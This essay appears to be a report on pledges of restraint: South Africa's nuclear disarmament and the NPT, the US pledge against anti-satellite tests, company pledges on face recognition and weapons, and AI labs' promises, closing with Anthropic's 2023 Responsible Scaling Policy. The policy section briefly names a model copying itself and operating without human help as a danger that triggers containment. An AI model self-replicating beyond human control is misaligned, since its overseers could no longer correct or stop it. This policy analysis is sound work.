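South Africa's apartheid government decided in 1978 to build a secret nuclear deterrent and produced six devices. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled on 26 February 1990, two weeks after he released Nelson Mandela from prison. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk revealed only in March 1993 that the weapons had existed.

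By 1990 the South African government had much less use for a nuclear deterrent. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement signed in 1988, and Soviet support for South Africa's enemies was declining. Armscor, the state arms company, no longer wanted to continue the programme. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) shows from newly opened archives that disarmament also offered a way out of isolation. Britain, for instance, told Pretoria that European countries would probably lift their ban on nuclear cooperation if South Africa signed the NPT. South Africa later gained material and other advantages from its nuclear diplomacy, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Diplomacy Since the Termination of Its Nuclear Weapons Programme* (van Wyk, 2014).

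South Africa gave up a working nuclear arsenal and made the decision hard to reverse. It destroyed the weapons blueprints, closed the plant that had produced its highly enriched uranium, and let international inspectors check its records. No other country had voluntarily given up nuclear weapons it had built.

South Africa's disarmament record benefited politicians who had played no part in building the bomb. Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) took power in 1994, and one of its officials, Abdul Minty, had campaigned against the apartheid bomb for decades. The new government could therefore speak for a country that had disarmed, and it had no change of mind of its own to explain.

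Its opportunity came in 1995, when the NPT's members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Many countries without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, which would let them press the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm. Minty (1995) complained in *The South African concept on nukes* that the treaty had given those powers "a virtual monopoly".

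South African diplomats privately favoured extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a series of fixed periods, with a new vote before each one. On 1 April 1995, about two weeks before the conference, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them and chose indefinite extension, combined with principles for judging what the nuclear powers did afterwards. The diplomats Peter Goosen and Jean du Preez had a day to write the first draft of the principles, which included progress towards a test ban and cuts in nuclear arsenals. South Africa showed fifteen versions to other delegations before submitting the list to the main negotiating group.

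The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. South Africa helped make that possible, but Onderco and Van Wyk think extension would probably have gone through even if South Africa had opposed it. Canada was collecting signatures in favour and needed ninety. Two weeks before the conference, German diplomats counted 101 countries as firm supporters and another twelve as leaning that way. Onderco and Van Wyk think South Africa mainly influenced the terms of the extension. Without its principles, they would have expected a bitter fight over voting and a weaker treaty.

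Most of the lobbying came from the United States, which was keeping thousands of nuclear weapons while asking most of the world to renounce them permanently. President Bill Clinton told Mbeki that permanent renewal was his "top foreign policy priority", and American envoys pressed the case around the world. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes the campaign's success to American power after the Cold War, which let Washington entrench an arrangement that many governments considered unjust.

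The nuclear powers helped secure the 1995 extension of the NPT by accepting principles that committed them to further steps. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, the former diplomat Du Preez recalls the "solemn promises" behind the extension. The last two review cycles before 2026 ended without consensus, and he describes the divisions as at least as wide as in 1995.

### Anti-satellite tests

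In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile launched from the ground. The collision created more than 3,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit eighteen years later. The White House protested that the test was inconsistent with the two countries' hopes of cooperating in space.

Thirteen months later the US Navy shot down a failed American spy satellite. Officials described this as protecting people on the ground from its toxic fuel, not as a weapons test. The interception created about 175 trackable pieces of debris, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. The United States could defend the interception as far less harmful than China's test, but it had still demonstrated the capability it had just criticised China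 for testing. It had already destroyed a satellite in 1985.

India destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from Earth in 2019, and Russia did the same in November 2021. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not conduct these destructive "direct-ascent" tests, and she invited other countries to make the same commitment.

The American pledge not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles was the least demanding of the three renunciations. It made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Pentagon strongly supported it because American forces depend heavily on satellites that debris could destroy. The Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue* (2025) adds that the pledge still allows the United States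 to develop these missiles and use them in a war. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States could also keep testing them against simulated targets.

A country that has already hit a satellite gives up less by renouncing anti-satellite tests than one that never has. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the United States would almost certainly not have pledged to renounce them if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in wartime.

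On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Of the other three countries that had destroyed satellites in this way, China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained. Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria also voted against it, and Pakistan was among the other abstainers.

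Opponents of the American proposal cited the United States' own record. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023), which draws on official statements and a small number of interviews, reports Russia's complaint that the United States proposed the limit only after its own tests had succeeded. Iran called the proposal hypocritical, and Russia said it would leave some states without a shield while others still had a sword. A Chinese expert said the United States could destroy another satellite and again call it something other than a test.

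These governments had other reasons to vote no. China and Russia wanted a binding treaty on weapons in space, and both objected that the resolution did not cover developing or deploying anti-satellite missiles. The Russian expert Sooi interviewed said Russia voted no partly because its adversaries were promoting the resolution. Russia would probably have voted the same way even if it had no American tests to complain about.

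By November 2024, 38 countries, including the United States, had made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023). That is about a quarter of the number that voted for the idea, and well short of the third of all states at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm to reach its tipping point.

A South African official, speaking personally, told Sooi that many developing countries lack the technical and legal experts to assess such a commitment, a reason for hesitation that has little to do with hypocrisy. The official also felt that rich countries were telling others not to reach certain milestones they had already reached themselves. A Philippine official thought the countries with the missiles should be the ones to renounce testing them.

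Russia has a rival pledge, made in 2004, not to be the first to place weapons in space, although the Soviet Union had put more than a dozen there between 1963 and 1982. In 2014 the General Assembly endorsed the idea by 126 votes to 4, with 46 abstentions. By October 2025, 37 countries had made the Russian pledge, almost exactly as many as had made the American one. Both sponsors had done something close to what they now opposed, yet a few dozen countries joined each pledge. Political alignment probably explains much of this. A diplomat from the Non-Aligned Movement, which most developing countries belong to, said that members who voted for the American text felt they should also support a Chinese and Russian draft treaty.

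The American pledge is also narrow enough for the United States to keep it while building other space weapons. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes President Donald Trump's January 2025 order for a missile defence system with interceptors in orbit. These interceptors might be able to attack satellites, but the pledge covers only tests of missiles launched from Earth. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that an American panel wanted to lift policy limits on developing and using anti-satellite weapons.

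It is hard to tell whether the pledge has changed anyone's behavior. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts sixteen destructive tests since 1968. At that rate, several years could easily pass without a test even if there were no pledge.

### The linkage debate

Researchers have debated nuclear weapons for longer. According to the linkage argument, when nuclear powers disarm, other countries become more willing to do without nuclear weapons or to help stop their spread. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the nuclear powers promised in the NPT to work towards disarmament. Cutting their arsenals shows that they are keeping their side of the bargain and gives the treaty more legitimacy.

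Opponents reply that governments build nuclear weapons because of threats to their security. A study released by the US Department of Defense concludes that the evidence does not support the idea that a smaller American arsenal makes other countries less likely to seek them.

In 2012, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reviewed the linkage argument, which holds that nuclear disarmament helps persuade other governments not to build nuclear weapons, in the journal *International Security*. He divided it into several claims, since disarmament might affect other governments through their sense of fairness, through norms or through domestic politics. It might also backfire if allies that rely on American nuclear protection began to doubt it and considered building their own weapons. On balance, Knopf expected disarmament to help somewhat, but he thought other influences on governments would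 often matter more.

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, tested the argument statistically. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, used data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. In that period it grew from a couple of bombs to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, and then shrank to about 5,000. He examined whether its size was related to three kinds of behaviour:

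- whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons
- whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without the bomb
- how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council

He found no relationship between the American arsenal and any of them. After he accounted for security, economic and political factors, the arsenal explained little or nothing more.

The finding is evidence against a simple version of linkage, in which each cut in warheads makes proliferation a little less likely, but the data can't rule out a moderate effect. Every country faces the same American arsenal in a given year, so 67 years of data provide only 67 values of the main variable, and each value is close to the one before. Only nine countries after the United States have built nuclear weapons, so there are also few cases of proliferation to study.

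The arsenal peaked a year before the NPT opened for signature, and some of the deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended. This makes it hard for a statistical model to separate the effect of fewer warheads from the effects of the new treaty or the Soviet collapse. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises a similar doubt about whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect. If cuts reassured some countries but worried allies, those effects could also cancel out.

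*Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (2017) criticises Kroenig for leaving out where the United States stations its troops, ships and aircraft. It argues that other governments are more likely to encounter, and therefore fear, American conventional forces than American nuclear weapons. It agrees with him that few leaders probably study the American nuclear arsenal before deciding whether to build a bomb. If this is right, a government that cuts its nuclear weapons but keeps a powerful conventional force may look almost as threatening as before.

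The study's biggest limitation as a test of hypocrisy is that the United States never stopped being a nuclear power. A critic who thinks no state with nuclear weapons can ask others to forgo them would object to 5,000 warheads as much as to 31,000. Kroenig found that partial disarmament had no detectable effect, but the study leaves open whether complete disarmament by a major nuclear power would have one.

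### Whether an owner can lead

South Africa is the only one of these advocates to have given up nuclear weapons completely, and it had unusual influence in 1995. Non-aligned governments that distrusted the United States listened to South Africa, which used that influence to shape the terms of a treaty. But they would have listened anyway because of Mandela's prestige and the end of apartheid, so only part of its influence can have come from disarmament.

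The other evidence suggests that a country can keep a capability and still persuade others to forgo it, at least those that don't already have it. The United States secured the indefinite extension of the NPT while keeping its nuclear arsenal, and won 155 votes against anti-satellite tests after destroying two satellites. But most of the countries that agreed had no plans to build nuclear weapons or conduct such tests.

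States that gave up a capability have had much less success persuading rivals that also had it. The Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons, and China, India and Russia declined to support the resolution on anti-satellite tests. The United States gave up little in each case and acted partly out of self-interest, so rivals had little reason to trust its motives. A larger sacrifice might have been more convincing, but it would also have left the United States more exposed if the others had not followed.

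Rivals may care less about an owner's sincerity than about what it offers them. Russia regards anti-satellite missiles as closely connected to missile defence, which has been one of its main military worries for decades, and the American pledge did not address missile defence. The Russian expert told Sooi that Russia needed its own concerns addressed: "There must always be some kind of give and take." An advocate that has already disarmed can no longer offer to limit its own weapons in return.

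## Companies that pledged restraint on face recognition and weapons

Technology companies also promise restraint, usually in letters or blog posts, with no treaty to back the promises or inspectors to check them. IBM, the police supplier Axon, Google and a group of robot makers each made such a promise between 2018 and 2022, and all four promises have since come under strain. Only Google openly dropped its pledge. The others maintain that they are keeping theirs, and whether they are depends largely on what exactly they promised.

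### IBM and the British biometrics contract

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (quoted in Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). He added that IBM opposed anyone's use of such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic rights.

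Krishna didn't define "general purpose", and some press coverage went further than his letter, such as Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech*. That September, IBM singled out one-to-many systems, which search a whole database for a matching face. It called them the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. One-to-one systems compare a face with a single stored photo, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it.

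By then IBM was already working on police databases in Britain. About two months after Krishna's letter, the Home Office, the country's interior ministry, signed a £7 million contract with the company. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM was to supply an interface through which police could search national records, using a matching algorithm the police already had.

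A much larger contract, worth £54.7 million over five years, followed in the summer of 2023. UKAuthority reported options to extend it for up to three more years. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, the plan was to start with fingerprint matching, then add one-to-many face matching for immigration officials and finally for the police.

IBM denied any conflict with its pledge. Its spokesman said the system identified suspects using a database of fingerprints and photos, and could not accept video, which is normally needed to scan a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no one-to-many use of face recognition is compatible with human rights law, and that IBM should honour its earlier statements.

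IBM can argue that it kept to the wording of its 2020 letter, since a system built for one ministry is arguably not general-purpose software and looking up a suspect's photo is not obviously mass surveillance. But IBM had itself singled out one-to-many matching as the most dangerous kind of face recognition, and it was now building a one-to-many system for police and border officials. The letter therefore misled anyone who took it to mean that IBM had finished with face recognition.

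There is no public evidence that IBM lost a customer or an employee over the dispute. Its largest rivals, Amazon and Microsoft, had stopped selling face recognition to American police forces within days of Krishna's letter, though they too were reacting to the protests over Floyd's death. They did not treat IBM's contract as a reason to lift their bans. When Wilding asked in 2023, Amazon confirmed that its ban still stood, and Microsoft pointed to a policy that still prohibited use by American police. But both bans applied only to police in the United States, so either company could have bid for a contract like IBM's without breaking its word.

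### Axon's cameras and drones

Axon, which makes Tasers, is also the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. In June 2019 its AI ethics board, made up of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for those cameras. The board was particularly worried about unequal accuracy across races and genders.

Axon's promise was narrower than the board's request. The board asked Axon not to proceed with developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. But Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, said only that the company would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". He also said his researchers would keep evaluating the technology, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition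 deployment* (2019). Four months later, California barred police from using face recognition on body cameras for three years. Axon's decision gave supporters of the ban a useful example, but cities such as San Francisco had begun restricting the technology before Axon's announcement.

The board's relationship with Axon broke down over drones. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, in schools and public places. He had not consulted the board about this use.

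Nine of the twelve members resigned four days later. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". The same day, Axon said it was halting the project, according to Balsamo's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022). The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the company kept exploring the idea and bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, in July 2023. Axon had not shipped any Taser drones. It had also replaced the board with an advisory council led by one of its own executives.

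Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it and the Edmonton police in Canada announced a trial. About 50 officers wore cameras that searched for some 7,000 people on two watch lists, one of people flagged as dangerous and one of people wanted on serious warrants. Trained colleagues reviewed the results later, so the officers did not learn of any match on the street. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial research and "not a launch", and justified it by saying that the technology had become much more accurate, oversight had become clearer and police elsewhere were already using it.

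Smith had said "at this time" in 2019, so the trial is hard to call a broken promise, and new information is the kind of reason that made people in the experiments less inclined to see hypocrisy. But Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Sentinel Colorado, that Axon should disclose its evaluations and that police and vendors should not make such decisions alone. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Because of the resignations, the board that had found the technology unready no longer existed to judge whether it had improved enough.

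Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that the police had begun the trial before her office had finished assessing it. Biometric Update quotes her as saying there is "no exception in the act for pilots". The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her approval. When Biometric Update published *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* in April 2026, the police still had to report on the trial before taking any further step.

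Police forces kept buying Axon's cameras. Toronto gave the company a contract without competitive bidding in late 2025. Azizi Kashi (2026) found in *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras* that Axon was lobbying the federal government and four provinces. Ottawa's police agreed to a $27.2 million contract that runs until 2031, but their risk assessment states that the cameras use no face recognition, according to Biometric Update. Axon (2026) did not list face recognition among the features of its next camera, which it announced in October and which has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The company has tested face recognition, which it once ruled out, but does not seem to have put it on general sale.

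Axon's main competitor, Motorola Solutions, has not followed it. Motorola told the Associated Press that it could add face recognition to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively, though it did not rule out doing so later. Motorola had not waited for Axon before selling face recognition to police. Smith told Quartz in 2019 that Motorola was already selling them other products that used it.

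### Google and weapons

Google made its pledge after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, by The Next Web's count. Google decided to let the contract lapse, and that June it published a set of AI principles.

Google's list of "AI applications we will not pursue" included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. Fortune (2018) noted at the time that it was unclear which weapons "principal purpose" covered.

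Keeping the pledge may have cost Google money. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have had little chance of winning anyway.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the campaign group EPIC accused the company of breaking a promise. A year later, Google (2026) still said that "our AI Principles" guided its work, and added that it had updated them. Readers who remember only the 2018 version could easily think the principles still include the list.

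In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) doubted that Google could enforce those limits. One said Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

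Google might have signed the same contract under its old principles, since injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Google therefore seems to still follow part of the old norm internally, even though it has dropped the public promise.

Google's employees objected again, with less effect. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 600 had signed a letter against the deal, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The total later reached about a thousand, a quarter of the 2018 figure, although the workforce had roughly doubled since then. Google went ahead with the deal and told staff that it was proud to work with the military.

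A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal. The smaller protest therefore doesn't show that employees cared less. Google had made the pledge because employees had bargaining power, and it could drop the pledge more easily once they had less of it.

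OpenAI faced a stronger backlash than Google over a similar contract, including a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. It had signed soon after publicly supporting the limits that Anthropic had demanded from the Pentagon. Yet legal experts told Nolan that Google's terms looked weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI may have fared worse because its contradiction was days old and obvious, whereas Google had abandoned its pledge more than a year earlier. But OpenAI also signed first, and its main product is easy to cancel, which may explain the difference instead.

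### Robot makers and their customers

In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and its Chinese competitor Unitree, published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their own mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They said they did not object to the existing technologies governments use for defence and law enforcement.

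Armed robot dogs have appeared since then, and several looked like Unitree's. In 2023 US Marines in California test-fired a rocket launcher from one. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed another with a rifle on its back, during a joint exercise with Cambodia. An American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower the same year. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military.

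None of these cases shows that Unitree armed a robot. Its cheaper models cost a few thousand dollars and are widely available, so an army can buy one through a dealer and attach a gun. Viewers can identify the robot from footage, but not who sold it or what the seller knew. Unitree would have broken its pledge if it had fitted a weapon itself or knowingly helped someone else do so. In May 2025, leaders of a US House committee on China asked the government to investigate the company's alleged military ties, but the allegations don't prove that it did either.

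The promise to review customers is a fairer test of the maker, though the words "when possible" make it hard to break. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, and in 2023 it supported a Massachusetts bill to restrict armed robots generally. The bill would have bound Boston Dynamics as well as its competitors, but the company would have given up less because it had already renounced arming robots.

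Unitree's business has not visibly suffered. Its founder said in 2025 that annual revenue had passed 1 billion yuan, about $140 million, and the company was preparing to list its shares. Ghost Robotics, an American rival, had let a partner mount a rifle on one of its robots a year before the pledge, which it did not sign.

### Why the market did not punish them

Axon's sales also kept growing. In 2023 Smith was aiming for $2 billion in revenue by 2025, according to The Markup, and the company reached that a year early. None of the four cases offers clear evidence of lost sales, possibly because the customers were not the people the pledges protected. The Home Office wanted face matching, and the Pentagon wanted AI without a supplier's veto. The pledges protected people such as passers-by whose faces a camera scans. Axon's ethics board had recognized this problem and urged the company to treat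 the community, not the police, as its ultimate customer.

The companies most clearly lost credibility with people who had worked for them or lent them their reputations. Axon lost most of its independent advisers and, as a result, some of its ability to shape the rules. In January 2023 the former advisers published their own recommendations for Taser drones, which included approval by local lawmakers and a ban on letting a drone decide to use force. Axon had once been able to present such advice as part of its own good governance, but its critics were now offering it directly to legislators.

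In military AI, competitors seem to have influenced Google's reversal rather than the other way round, which gives little support to the idea that one company's reversal frees the rest to follow. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to the US military that November, both before Google changed its principles. By 2026 Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar Pentagon terms. Each new contract made refusal look more eccentric, whether or not the company signing it had ever pledged restraint.

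### Promises that make no news

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies break such promises, because kept promises seldom make the news. Suppose fifty companies pledge not to sell a technology and five break the pledge. If newspapers report all five reversals but only two of the forty-five pledges that held, a reader will find seven cases and conclude that about 70 per cent of pledges fail, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Motorola's restraint came up in a report about Axon's trial, and Google's withdrawal from the drone contest became public only on the day of its Pentagon deal.

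The same selection effect makes breaking a promise look less damaging than it is. Companies can estimate the reaction before they act, and those that expect to lose important customers or staff have good reason to keep their word. Those that break it are disproportionately companies that expected little backlash. Even their losses are partly hidden, since an engineer who quietly turns down a job at Axon or Google leaves no public record.

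## What the AI labs warned of, promised and built

Google could promise not to build weapons because it had many other products to sell. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have no such fallback, since advanced AI is both their main product and the technology they warn about. Founders of all three warned about it before starting their companies.

### OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December the two men announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, with themselves as co-chairs. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

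The founders said they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They planned to publish their research and share any patents. They didn't ask anyone to refrain from building AI.

OpenAI made firmer promises in its Charter of April 2018. It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Typically, this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI would have to judge the other project's values and chances of success. The Charter also contains an early version of the argument for building AI in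 order to steer its development. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

The following February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as fake news and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had already published their own copy, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI gave up little by holding GPT-2 back, since it had no product to sell, and the students' copy showed that one laboratory's restraint could delay the technology's release only briefly.

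A month after withholding GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size and training data secret for competitive and safety reasons. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit kept control and held a stake of about 26 per cent.

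Altman continued to warn about AI. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and he proposed licences for the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

OpenAI is best described as building to steer, because its founders always intended to build the technology. They did make commitments about openness and profit, which the company later reversed publicly, giving reasons. But Musk alleged in lawsuits from 2024 onwards that Altman had misled him about keeping OpenAI a non-profit. If that is true, the change was closer to a concealed breach. OpenAI responded by publishing emails in which Musk had supported a for-profit structure in 2017.

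### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014, when he called it probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon. In 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate it before disaster struck. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Musk had helped to fund, published an open letter that he signed. It called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Thirteen days earlier, Musk had incorporated a company, X.AI, in Nevada. Newspapers found the filing in April, and he launched xAI publicly in July.

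The letter did not literally forbid any of this, and xAI probably never trained a model that it ruled out. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, after the six months had ended, and Grok was weaker than GPT-4 in the company's own tests. But someone who saw Musk's signature in March would hardly have guessed that he had just founded a competitor, so the signature was a false signal in the sense that psychologists use.

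At the launch, Musk made a building-to-steer argument: he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but this seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He later said he had signed the letter knowing it would be futile. If so, he didn't change his mind between March and July, but he had asked others to stop without expecting them to.

The dispute over Musk is about when he decided to compete. If he decided only after the letter failed, he made an honest attempt at restraint before building AI to influence its direction. If he had already decided when he signed, he seems to have concealed a breach of the restraint he was calling for until newspapers found the company's filing weeks later. Registering a company is some evidence of a plan, but it is a much smaller step than training a model.

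### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls their theory that a company which built AI carefully could make the whole industry's AI safer, not only its own models.

Anthropic came closest to a written promise about the frontier in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and it explained why it had held back Claude's release in 2022. But it also argued that safety researchers needed to work with the most capable models, and it did not promise that its products would always trail its competitors'.

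People seem to have heard different things from Anthropic in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both said that conversations with Amodei gave them the impression that Anthropic would not release models that pushed the frontier forward. Yet in the spring of 2023, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic was showing other investors plans for a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. It also told them that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version beat GPT-4 on common tests.

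Anthropic is now one of the leading AI labs. It announced its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Ten days later it listed on the stock market after raising $81 billion, the largest initial share sale on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

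### The race to the top

Amodei's case for taking part has five premises:

1. Many companies and governments can build powerful AI, so it will arrive with or without Anthropic. If careful companies stay out, authoritarian states may control it.
2. The danger is not a fixed probability. It depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and good choices can make it very small.
3. A company can take this care and still succeed commercially.
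4. When it does, its rivals copy its practices.
5. The resulting gain in safety outweighs the harm that one more strong competitor does.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and Amodei describes several ways it can happen. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Better-informed outsiders can press the whole industry to improve. Companies also compete for staff, so when a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

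Amodei says he is not describing a race to build a safe system before a careless rival builds a dangerous one. But he concedes that his approach works better for the company in the lead, which can pull others upward more strongly, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

The footnote weakens the case for leading. If Anthropic could influence its rivals from third place, the benefit of being first is only the additional influence that first place brings, and this has to outweigh all the acceleration that comes from leading. Amodei estimates neither. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record validates the strategy. His story about recruits is decent evidence that rivals notice good practices, though he isn't a neutral witness. It doesn't show that Anthropic has made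 the world safer, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the company.

Critics usually dispute the first or second premise. Someone who thinks no company yet knows how to build superhuman AI safely can accept the whole story about recruits and still reject the conclusion, because copying Anthropic's precautions would then leave everyone in danger.

### What the 2023 policy required

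The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 was meant to make such care concrete. Anthropic (2023) modelled it on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed an early ability to copy itself and operate without human help. Each level came with "containment" measures, mainly security against theft, and "deployment" measures for models in use.

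Anthropic promised to pause training, delay deployment or both whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet these standards. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for the idea, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

The procedure was specific. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months, using tests designed to give a warning well before the real danger point. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate:

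- If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and carry on.
- If the model was close to the next level, it would not resume until it had defined that level and put the containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, it would immediately lock down access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

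Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. It ruled out ordinary competition as a reason, saying in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

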